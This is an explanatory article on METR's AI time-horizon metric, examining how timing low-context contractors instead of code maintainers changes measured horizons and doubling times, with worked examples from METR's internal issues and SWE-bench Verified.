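# Low-context human baselines in AI time-horizon measurements

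## How time horizons are measured and who sets the human times

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the agent completes at a given success rate, normally 50%. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line, that let it carry out a task in many steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasts of AI progress now rely heavily on this doubling time.

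Time horizons are appealing largely because almost anyone has a sense of what two hours of work means, while a benchmark score of 60% is hard to interpret in practice. But METR's human times come mostly from skilled contractors who had never seen the task or the code before, and someone who has worked on a project for years can often finish the same work much sooner. Readers therefore need to know who was timed to interpret a two-hour horizon.

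### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. People attempt the tasks while being timed, and their results give each task a human time. Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with partial scores, they set a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

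A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long they take the agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its measurements, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

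Agents succeed often on tasks that are short for people and seldom on long ones. To summarise that decline in one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the human time for that task. Fitting the curve to each agent separately gives h, the time horizon, and β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

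h is the 50% horizon because when a task's human time t equals h, log h − log t is zero, so β times it is zero whatever the steepness, and σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The predicted success rate is above one half for shorter tasks, where log h − log t is positive, and below one half for longer ones.

The same formula gives horizons at other success rates. For 80%, β(log h − log t) must equal log 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. An agent with that slope and a two-hour 50% horizon should complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

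These are averages over many tasks, so a model with a 50% success rate need not have a 50% chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every human time were ten times as long and the agents' runs stayed the same, the best-fitting horizon would also be ten times as long. The doubling time would not change, because every model's horizon would increase by the same factor. It could change if the human times were too long by one factor on short tasks and by another on long tasks.

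Human time is also an imperfect guide to what agents find hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. In that fit, difficulty for AI barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumes in its formula.

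### The tasks

The 2025 paper drew its 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster, all rated at eight hours. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step questions that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote the SWAA questions because models as weak as GPT-2 failed every longer task.

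Among the longer tasks, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation has a human time of 9 minutes. The human time is 56 minutes for working out conversion rules from examples and writing a script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. It is eight hours for writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

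Many HCAST and SWAA tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues weight each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n so that large families do not dominate the fit.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even with the larger collection, METR has warned on its web page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

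### The baseliners

METR calls the people it times baseliners. For HCAST and RE-Bench, they were outside contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they could not use AI tools.

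METR paid contractors for up to eight hours on a task. On HCAST, they earned one bonus for completing a task and another for being faster than other baseliners, so they had good reason to hurry. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme also rewarded contractors for making a quick guess, or for abandoning a hard task and moving on to one with better expected earnings.

The paper uses more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. HCAST and RE-Bench account for 558 of them, of which 286 succeeded. SWAA accounts for the other 249, of which 236 succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically has only about four attempts.

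METR combines several attempts at a task into one human time by taking the geometric mean of the successful ones. Three successes of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, for example, give 60 minutes (the cube root of their product), while the ordinary average is 70. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and because it better predicts the agents' success. But in a discussion of the measure's limits for METR (2026), first author Thomas Kwa estimates that the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

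Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts from the calculation, partly because a proper estimate of success against time would have needed far more attempts per task, and partly because many failures had causes that do not apply to an AI model, such as the contractor lacking the right expertise, getting bored, or giving up for no clear reason. This biases the human times downward, because contractors who are slow or get stuck drop out of the sample. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures would raise horizons by 28–47%.

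Some tasks have no usable human attempts. In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks from evidence such as test runs under looser conditions and the times of similar tasks. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the enlarged collection use an expert's estimate instead of measured times.

The other two suites used different procedures. RE-Bench contractors had a fixed eight hours, could use AI tools, and tried to get the best score they could. METR assigned every RE-Bench task a human time of eight hours and set the pass mark for agents at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. SWAA tasks were too short for the contractors' setup, which adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, so METR staff answered the questions in a purpose-built web application. The recorded time covered only reading the question and choosing an answer.

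METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of it reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An insider doing a similar task at work would skip most of that.

### Context and skill

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use to complete a task, but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. Their example is a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer, the developer who looks after it and approves changes, remembers earlier bugs and can guess the cause of this one. She knows where in the code to look, and she knows her organisation's priorities well enough to judge whether a quick patch will do or the problem needs a thorough repair. A capable developer from outside has to work all of this out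 or do without it.

Skill, unlike context, goes with a person from one project to the next. An excellent engineer on her first day at a new company has plenty of skill but almost no context, while a mediocre one who has spent three years on the same code may know which file to open. Under this definition, general technical knowledge counts as skill, even when someone has to look it up. For example, the baseliners in METR's recordings spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port, which many outside experts know.

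The distinction between context and skill matters because METR's contractors differ from ordinary employees in both, with opposite effects on the human times. They have much less context than the average employee, which lengthens the times. Kwa and colleagues think they are also much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them, though Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's pool. Finding out which effect is larger requires timing outsiders and insiders on the same piece of work.

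### Whose minutes the horizon counts

Timing newcomers instead of maintainers can overstate an agent's time horizon. Suppose every task in a set takes a maintainer 10 minutes and a newcomer 100, and an agent solves half of them. The agent's horizon is 10 minutes if METR times maintainers and 100 minutes if it times newcomers, even though its performance is the same. The factor of ten is the context gap, which is the baseliner's time on a task divided by the maintainer's.

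Both figures are correct, and 100 minutes is the useful one for a manager who would otherwise hire a freelancer new to the project. But it would mislead her if she took it to mean 100 minutes of her own team's time. If newcomers still take ten times as long as her maintainers, jobs that take the maintainers 100 minutes would take a newcomer about 1,000. That is ten times longer than the tasks of which the agent completed half. With the slope from the earlier example (β = 0.86), the formula predicts that the agent would succeed on about 12% of these jobs.

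Nguyen and Fithian list several conditions for a valid time horizon, including that the human time should have an objective meaning that is the same across different tasks. They explicitly assume this in their own analysis, which addresses other questions.

METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that somebody with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could complete in two hours. It says its human times probably overestimate how long experts take, since professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs have far more context. According to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do eight hours of a high-context professional's work.

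The gap is probably much smaller than tenfold on METR's own tasks, because METR designed them to need little context. Each is a self-contained piece of work that a person can finish within a time limit. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and come with any code, data or documentation the task requires. A stand-alone script for converting data, for example, has no history of old bugs and no organisation with priorities, so an insider would know hardly anything that a newcomer doesn't. Kwa and colleagues claim only that this design "somewhat mitigates" the problem, which seems fair.

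That protection ends once somebody applies the figure to ordinary work. METR observes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. A developer who asks whether an agent with a two-hour horizon can take over her two-hour jobs is counting the time they take her, and a newcomer may need a very different amount of time on code that she knows well. On a handful of issues from one of METR's repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

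## METR's internal pull requests: contractors timed against maintainers

The 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers comes from a small experiment in which Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on five issues from ordinary work in one of METR's own code repositories. An issue is a written request for a change to the code, such as a bug report. They also gave the issues to three AI models.

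The models did worse than METR's formula predicts from the maintainers' times, but about as well as it predicts from the baseliners' times. Both this result and the gap in working times are based on only four pairs of times.

### The issues and the review

The issues were recent jobs that METR's staff needed done, and the solutions could not have been in the models' training data. METR numbered the issues 1, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Issue 9 asked for two separate jobs, so METR split it into 9-1 and 9-2, which made six jobs in all.

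Issue 11, which called for short comments in ten Python files, was the simplest for the maintainers. Another issue called for adding a missing step that creates a folder in one stage of a data pipeline. Kwa and colleagues present Issue 1 as an easy issue and Issue 8 as a harder one, on which knowing the code can make a person much faster.

Instead of scoring the solutions with a program, METR had maintainers read each one as they would read a pull request, which is a proposed change that somebody has to approve before it enters the project. They scored it on four levels:

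| Score | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ready to merge as it stands |
| 0.75 | Has small blemishes, but good enough to merge |
| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before merging |
| 0 | Incorrect, and needs a fundamental rewrite |

METR also tried using contractors as reviewers, but their scores were much less consistent, correlating at 50–60% compared with 88–91% for the maintainers. Judging a change therefore seems to require context too. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to review a solution, about 2.3 times as long as the maintainers' 3.5 minutes. The difference in time taken to do the work was far larger.

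Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent is worth using only if its attempts and the time spent checking them cost less than having a maintainer do the job. On a five-minute job, the average review time of 3.5 minutes leaves at most 1.5 minutes saved. Easy issues were generally quicker to review than average, but an agent that failed half the time could still take up more of a maintainer's time than it saved.

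### How much longer the baseliners took

Kwa and colleagues report these times:

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Baseliner (minutes) | Ratio | Score of baseliner's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9-1 | 235 | none | | |
| 9-2 | 5 | 69 (on a slight variant) | 14 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | none | | |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 | 0.75 |

The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. On these four issues, the maintainers needed 35 minutes in total and the baseliners needed almost six hours.

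A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few issues. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts at its tasks fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If all four baseliners had been three times too slow, the average gap would still be about fourfold. The size of the gap is much less certain. With that much noise in each baseliner's time, the average ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 27, even if the maintainers' times are exact.

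The baseliner's solution to Issue 8 scored 0.25, so it still needed changes before a maintainer could merge it. Finishing the task would have taken longer than 113 minutes, so the low end of the 5–18x range is probably too low. METR usually counts only successful attempts, which would exclude Issue 8, and the geometric mean of the other three ratios is about 16. One of those three is also imperfect because the baseliner on Issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version of the task.

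The maintainers' times look rounded, with three of the four at exactly five minutes, and rounding matters a lot on jobs this short. Kwa and colleagues write that Issue 11 took maintainers less than five minutes. If it took three, the ratio for that issue would be 31 instead of 19. The recorded times may also leave out earlier thinking, since someone who has written an issue or discussed it with a colleague has often worked out part of the solution before starting.

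Short jobs also inflate the ratio because a newcomer has to read the instructions and set up before starting the work, as METR's recordings of short tasks showed. If each baseliner spent half an hour of their time on the METR issues this way, the average ratio for the remaining work would be about 8.

This fixed startup time makes it risky to apply the ratio to longer jobs. The three issues that took maintainers five minutes took baseliners 81 minutes on average, while the 20-minute issue took them 113. Baseliners therefore needed only 32 more minutes for an issue that took maintainers 15 minutes longer. These figures are consistent with a newcomer spending about 70 minutes getting oriented and then working at roughly half the maintainer's speed.

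Under that rule, a newcomer would take about nine and a half hours on Issue 9-1, 2.4 times the maintainer's 235 minutes, whereas a constant ratio of 12 would give nearly 50 hours. METR reports no baseliner time for this issue, though one could have helped distinguish the two patterns. Issue 8 is too weak as evidence to decide between them, because it is the only 20-minute issue with both times and its baseliner never finished it properly.

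The choice of repository probably favored the maintainers as well. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper, the repository holds the code for the paper's figures, so the maintainers were working on their own analysis code. Few employees know all of their company's software that well. But a newcomer might take longer to learn a large commercial codebase than METR's analysis scripts, so the gap between contractors and maintainers could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

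### What the models scored

METR gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the newer of two versions) and o1, in 107 runs altogether. The average review scores, with the number of runs in brackets, were:

| Issue | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 (5) | 0.45 (5) | 0.875 (6) |
| 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| 9-1 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| 9-2 | 0 (5) | 1 (5) | 0.85 (5) |
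| 10 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| 11 | 0.02 (12) | 0 (11) | 0 (8) |

On the four issues with both human times, the baseliners' solutions averaged 0.75. The best of the models, o1, averaged 0.43.

All three models are long superseded. Kwa and colleagues put o1's time horizon at 39 minutes, while by March 2026 METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The scores are therefore very weak evidence of what current agents could do with these issues, but they are still useful for testing whether contractors' or maintainers' working time better predicts an agent's success.

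### Which human times fit the models' results

Kwa and colleagues compared the models' results with the success rates expected from METR's benchmark tasks. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were "not inconsistent" with the contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that time horizons may correspond better to a low-context person's labor than to a high-context person's.

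A worked example for o1, which Kwa and colleagues do not give, illustrates how large the difference is. It uses METR's formula with o1's 39-minute horizon and the same slope of 0.86 as in the earlier examples.

The maintainer took five minutes on Issue 1. The natural logarithm of 39/5 is 2.05, and multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.77, which the logistic function converts to a predicted success rate of 0.85. The baseliner took 81 minutes. The logarithm of 39/81 is −0.73, and the same steps give a predicted success rate of 0.35. Both predictions are for the same model on the same issue, and they differ only because they use different people's times.

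The predictions for the four timed issues average 0.80 with the maintainers' times and 0.33 with the baseliners' times. The average review score is 0.43, much closer to the prediction from the baseliners' times. The exact slope has little effect on these averages, which stay within 0.78–0.83 and 0.31–0.35 if the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

The other two models show the same pattern when the calculation uses their own horizons and the same slope:

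| Model | Time horizon | Prediction from maintainers' times | Prediction from baseliners' times | Average review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 minutes | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Review scores differ from success rates because a solution that needs minor changes earns 0.25 even though it can't be merged yet, and a mergeable solution with a blemish earns only 0.75. For o1, the distinction makes little difference. If each run received one of the four scores, o1's averages imply that five or six of its six solutions to Issue 1 and four or five of its five solutions to Issue 9-2 were good enough to merge. None of its solutions to Issues 8 and 11 were. Counting the mergeable solutions as successes gives an average success rate between 0.41 and 0.50, which is still closer to 0.33 than to 0.80.

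The average also combines very different results, since o1 scored about 0.86 on two issues and zero on every attempt at the other two. Predictions based on the baseliners' times are between 0.29 and 0.38 for all four issues, so they don't show this split either. The two issues o1 could do were still the two that baseliners finished fastest, but with four issues, that would happen by chance one time in six.

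Repeating runs on the same task adds little evidence. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at the same task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. The 24 runs of o1 on the timed issues provide little more evidence than four observations would, one for each issue.

Suppose that o1 either can or cannot do each issue, with the probabilities from the formula. The chance of its actual results (success on Issues 1 and 9-2, failure on Issues 8 and 11) is then about 6% with the baseliners' times and 4% with the maintainers' times, which favors the baseliners' times by less than two to one. Issue 10 is further evidence against the maintainers' times, because o1 failed all five runs and the formula gives it a 64% chance on a 20-minute job. But Issue 10 has no baseliner's time, so the two can't be compared there.

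Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and all four maintainer times fall in that range. This is another reason to put little trust in the formula's separate predictions of 0.85 for a five-minute job and 0.64 for a 20-minute job, although their average would probably change less.

Stricter scoring could also explain part of o1's shortfall. METR fitted its curve to tasks scored by a program, whereas maintainers judged these solutions by whether they would accept them into the project. In later work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people score their work holistically than when an algorithm scores it. Here, an agent could write working code and still score 0.25. o1 might therefore have scored well below 0.80 even if the maintainers' times were the right measure of difficulty.

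Real work also tends to be messier than benchmark tasks. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on 16 properties, such as whether they involve a scarce resource or coordination in real time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that success drops by roughly 8 percentage points for each additional property. METR's tasks have 3.2 of these properties on average, and none has more than eight. For messiness alone to bring o1 down from 0.80 to 0.43, the internal issues would need to average almost eight. A five-minute job of adding comments doesn't seem that messy, so messiness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still account for some of the shortfall, together with the stricter marking.

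### Why the baseliners and the models struggled

The models' results may have been close to what the baseliners' times predict, but the two groups had trouble with different things. According to Kwa and colleagues, the baseliners often did not know the tools and techniques in the code. They had to find out what DVC was (a program that tracks data files and the steps that process them) or remind themselves how bootstrapping works (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data). The models consistently knew such things but seemed to struggle with the larger context that work in a real codebase requires.

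Issue 11 shows the difference most clearly. A baseliner needed more than an hour and a half to add the comments, but the result was good enough to merge. None of the models completed the issue in about 30 runs, even though writing a comment in Python is trivial for them. The hard part was presumably working out what the comments should say and where they were needed.

The models' habits on METR's other tasks suggest how they could miss such things. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 and attributed half of them to abandoning the task too early. In many of these, the agent submitted an answer before looking at all the code or information it needed. On another task, agents were told they could read about a programming interface in a local file, but even those that succeeded typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after getting an error.

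An agent that works this way will miss some requirements written in the repository, as well as those that only the maintainers know. It could catch the written ones by reading more carefully, but somebody would have to tell it the others, or it would have to infer them from the code.

The baseliners asked about DVC and bootstrapping. Knowing these is a matter of general technical skill, not context, so part of the 12-fold gap would disappear if METR hired people who already knew them. METR's own staff may also be more skilled in general than its contractors. The ratio therefore combines the effects of skill and of knowing the repository. To separate them, METR could time outsiders who know the same tools as the maintainers, or time the same baseliners again after a few weeks on the project.

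*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* draws a stronger conclusion from the experiment than Kwa and colleagues do. It argues that most software development requires a lot of context, so the important question for automation is how AI compares with people who have that context, and METR has measured the wrong thing. Designing tasks that need little context makes the comparison between newcomers and agents fairer, but it also removes the situation where people have their greatest advantage. The critique recommends building tasks with as much context as an average software job and timing people who already have that context.

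Tasks timed on insiders would better show how much of an insider's labor an agent could save. They would also need a new curve relating human time to agent success, since the existing one predicted far too much success when given the maintainers' times. Even with a new curve, it is unclear how well an insider's time would predict what agents can do. Three of METR's issues took the maintainers five minutes each, and o1 did well on two of them but failed every time on the third.

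## SWE-bench Verified: estimated times against timed newcomers

On METR's own issues, contractors took about 12 times as long as maintainers, but every issue with times for both groups took the maintainers 20 minutes or less, which left open whether the gap shrinks on longer work. In the same 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues also compared times on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that includes longer tasks. Contractors took about eight times the time METR had assigned to the shortest tasks, but only about 1.1 times the assigned time on tasks estimated at one to four hours.

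If the gap does shrink like this, the choice of whom to time affects the doubling time as well as the horizons. On SWE-bench Verified, models from 2023 and 2024 appeared to double their horizons about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's tasks.

### The benchmark and its time labels

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a benchmark of 500 issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. One set of tests then checks that the problem is gone, and another checks that the edit has not broken anything else. The agent cannot see either set.

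OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 candidate issues, with three developers checking each one. OpenAI dropped about two thirds, mostly for vague descriptions or tests that might reject a good solution.

The developers also estimated how long each issue would take to solve. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked them to imagine an experienced engineer who had already had a few hours to get to know the code. The estimate covers understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing it, and the developers chose from four time ranges. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that issues with longer estimates also had larger fixes:

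| Estimated time | Example in the instructions | Issues | Average lines changed | Time METR assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 196 | 5 | 3.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 259 | 14 | 30 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 42 | 50 | 120 minutes |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that needs a lot of research | 3 | | 480 minutes |

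Kwa and colleagues describe these labels as meant to represent a high-context maintainer's time. That seems too strong, because the imagined engineer has had only a few hours with the code, far less than a maintainer. This engineer's familiarity with the code is somewhere between that of METR's contractors and that of a maintainer, who might be faster. The labels also exclude the hours of familiarization, so if an engineer spent three hours learning the code and ten minutes on the fix, the issue would still count as taking under 15 minutes.

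The estimates may also be too low because the instructions told developers to open the original fix and study its tests before they reached the question about time, and a problem usually looks easier to someone who has seen the answer.

### METR's check of the labels

Kwa and colleagues had contractors make seven timed attempts at six of the issues. The four issues labeled under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. The two issues labeled one to four hours took between two and three hours each, and METR gives their average as 131.6 minutes. METR timed nobody on issues labeled 15 minutes to one hour, which make up half the benchmark.

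To compare these times with the labels, METR converted each range to a single number, the geometric mean of its two ends, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. For one to four hours, that gives √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes, so contractors took 1.1 times the assigned time.

The shortest range has no obvious lower end, and using zero would make the geometric mean zero. METR's 3.9 minutes appears to come from a lower end of one minute, since √(1 × 15) is about 3.9. Contractors took 8.4 times as long. With a lower end of five minutes, the assigned time would be 8.7 minutes and the ratio 3.8. Part of the eightfold gap therefore comes from how METR converted the range to a single time, since no developer estimated that an issue would take 3.9 minutes.

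The rest of the gap is harder to dismiss, because three of the four attempts took more than 15 minutes and their geometric mean is 2.2 times the top of the range. If the labels are right, these contractors took on average at least 2.2 times as long as the imagined engineer would have.

The longer issues have the same problem, because their true times could be anywhere from one to four hours. A constant ratio of 2.2 would fit both groups only if the short issues needed the full 15 minutes and the long ones just one hour. A shrinking ratio seems more likely, although Brand and Denain rightly say six issues are too few for strong conclusions. The four short times vary so much that a standard 95% confidence interval for their geometric mean runs from about 6 minutes to three hours.

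A fixed startup time could explain the times on METR's own issues, and it would fit these times too. A newcomer who needed half an hour to get oriented and then worked as fast as the imagined engineer would take about 34 minutes on a 3.9-minute issue and two and a half hours on a 120-minute issue, close to the times METR observed.

### How a shrinking gap changes the doubling time

Suppose one model solves half of the issues labeled under 15 minutes, and another model, released a year later, solves half of those labeled one to four hours. With METR's assigned times, the horizon grows from 3.9 to 120 minutes. That is a 31-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings in a year, so the doubling time is 74 days.

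With the contractors' times, the horizon grows only fourfold, from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes. That is two doublings, so the doubling time is six months. Both calculations use the same models and results. The contractors' times raise the earlier model's horizon by a factor of eight and hardly change the later one's, which makes the trend between them flatter.

The same reasoning works for any model if newcomers' times follow a simple rule:

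t_new = c × t^γ

Here t is the assigned time and t_new is the newcomer's time. The constant c sets the overall level of the ratio between them, and γ determines how that ratio changes with task length. If γ is 1, newcomers take c times as long on every task, and if γ is below 1, the ratio shrinks as tasks get longer.

Replacing t with t_new in METR's formula changes the horizon h in the same way, to c × h^γ. The logarithm of the new horizon is log c + γ log h, so c doesn't affect the growth rate, but γ multiplies it. The new doubling time is therefore the old one divided by γ.

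METR's averages give γ = log(131.6/32.9) / log(120/3.9), or about 0.40. Horizons measured in newcomer time would then take about 2.5 times as long to double as horizons based on the labels. This matters because forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the current horizon.

### The horizons of six models

Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for six models from published SWE-bench Verified results and the assigned times. The table compares these with the same models' horizons on METR's own tasks. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the SWE-bench horizons to newcomer time using the rule above.

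| Model | METR's tasks (minutes) | SWE-bench, assigned times (minutes) | First column divided by second | SWE-bench, newcomer time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 18 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 60 |
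| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 | 93 |

Claude 3 Opus's horizon is 7.8 times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while o1's is slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grows sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

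They suggest that the time labels are the reason. Weak models solve few issues beyond the easiest ones, so their horizons depend heavily on the times assigned to those issues. If these times are too short, the weak models' horizons will be too. Stronger models' horizons depend more on the longer issues, where the assigned times roughly match the contractors' times.

Converting to newcomer time supports this explanation. It lengthens the doubling time from 70 days to about 173, somewhat slower than on METR's tasks, so the different choice of worker could account for the whole difference in growth rates. But the estimate of γ depends on six issues and METR's choice of midpoints. If the true gap were a constant factor of 2.2, γ would be 1 and the doubling time would stay at 70 days.

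The horizons of the two weakest models are also extrapolations. Both are near one minute, well below 3.9 minutes, the shortest time METR assigned to any issue. We can infer that these models failed most of the easiest issues, but their exact horizons depend on how METR's curve continues below 3.9 minutes.

Even after the conversion to newcomer time, all six models have horizons two to four times longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. This means they did better on these issues than on METR's tasks that take newcomers equally long.

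One likely reason is that the models, unlike newcomers, had prior exposure to this code. Brand and Denain point out that language models have probably been trained on these popular projects, including their structure, style conventions and even some of the issues. Almost half the issues come from Django, a web framework. A contractor who has never opened Django's code has to spend time learning things that a model may have already learned in training.

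*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates human times for the issues without timing anyone. It infers each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time. Its estimates for SWE-bench Verified center on 4 to 15 minutes and rise with the developers' labels, which the paper presents as evidence that the method works.

The conversion relies mostly on METR's contractors, so these estimates should represent newcomers' times. But METR's contractors took much longer on even the easiest issues, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Models' prior knowledge of the projects could also explain this gap, because the method cannot distinguish issues that are quick for newcomers from issues that are easy for models that have seen the code. Combining several benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months, much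 closer to METR's main result than to 70 days.

### Why the trend stops in 2024

METR used the labels again in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which included SWE-bench Verified among nine benchmarks, but did not get a more certain estimate of the growth rate. The paper warns that estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applied the same midpoints to newer models in a study of 95 of the issues. Their horizons ranged from 4 minutes for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when METR counted solutions that passed the tests but maintainers would have rejected. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes, shorter than o1's 51 minutes in the earlier analysis, although on METR's own tasks it was more than three times as long as o1's. The two analyses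 used different sets of issues and different agent software, so they do not form a single trend. METR cautions that the range of task lengths is too narrow for confident conclusions about growth.

The benchmark has since become unsuitable for measuring the best models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited 138 issues that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some issues.

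By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed a top score of 97%, by Claude Opus 5, which failed 15 of the 500 issues. Even if all 15 were among the 45 issues estimated to take more than an hour, the model would have solved two thirds of that group, so a 50% horizon would depend almost entirely on extrapolation.

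## The 2025 randomized trial of experienced open-source developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested for METR how AI affects the speed of developers working on projects they already know. They had 16 developers complete 246 tasks from their own open-source projects and chose at random which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's contractor timings and the SWE-bench estimates don't cover this case, because both concern people working without AI and agents working without people.

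The developers used AI tools from early 2025, so the 19% slowdown does not show how current AI affects developers. The trial is still a rare chance to compare a model's time horizon with how much time people who know the code save or lose by using AI. METR had measured a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models the developers used.

### How the trial worked

The developers were regular contributors to large, established projects, such as the Haskell compiler GHC and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They had far more context than METR's baseliners or the hypothetical engineer used for the SWE-bench labels, who was assumed to have spent only a few hours with the code.

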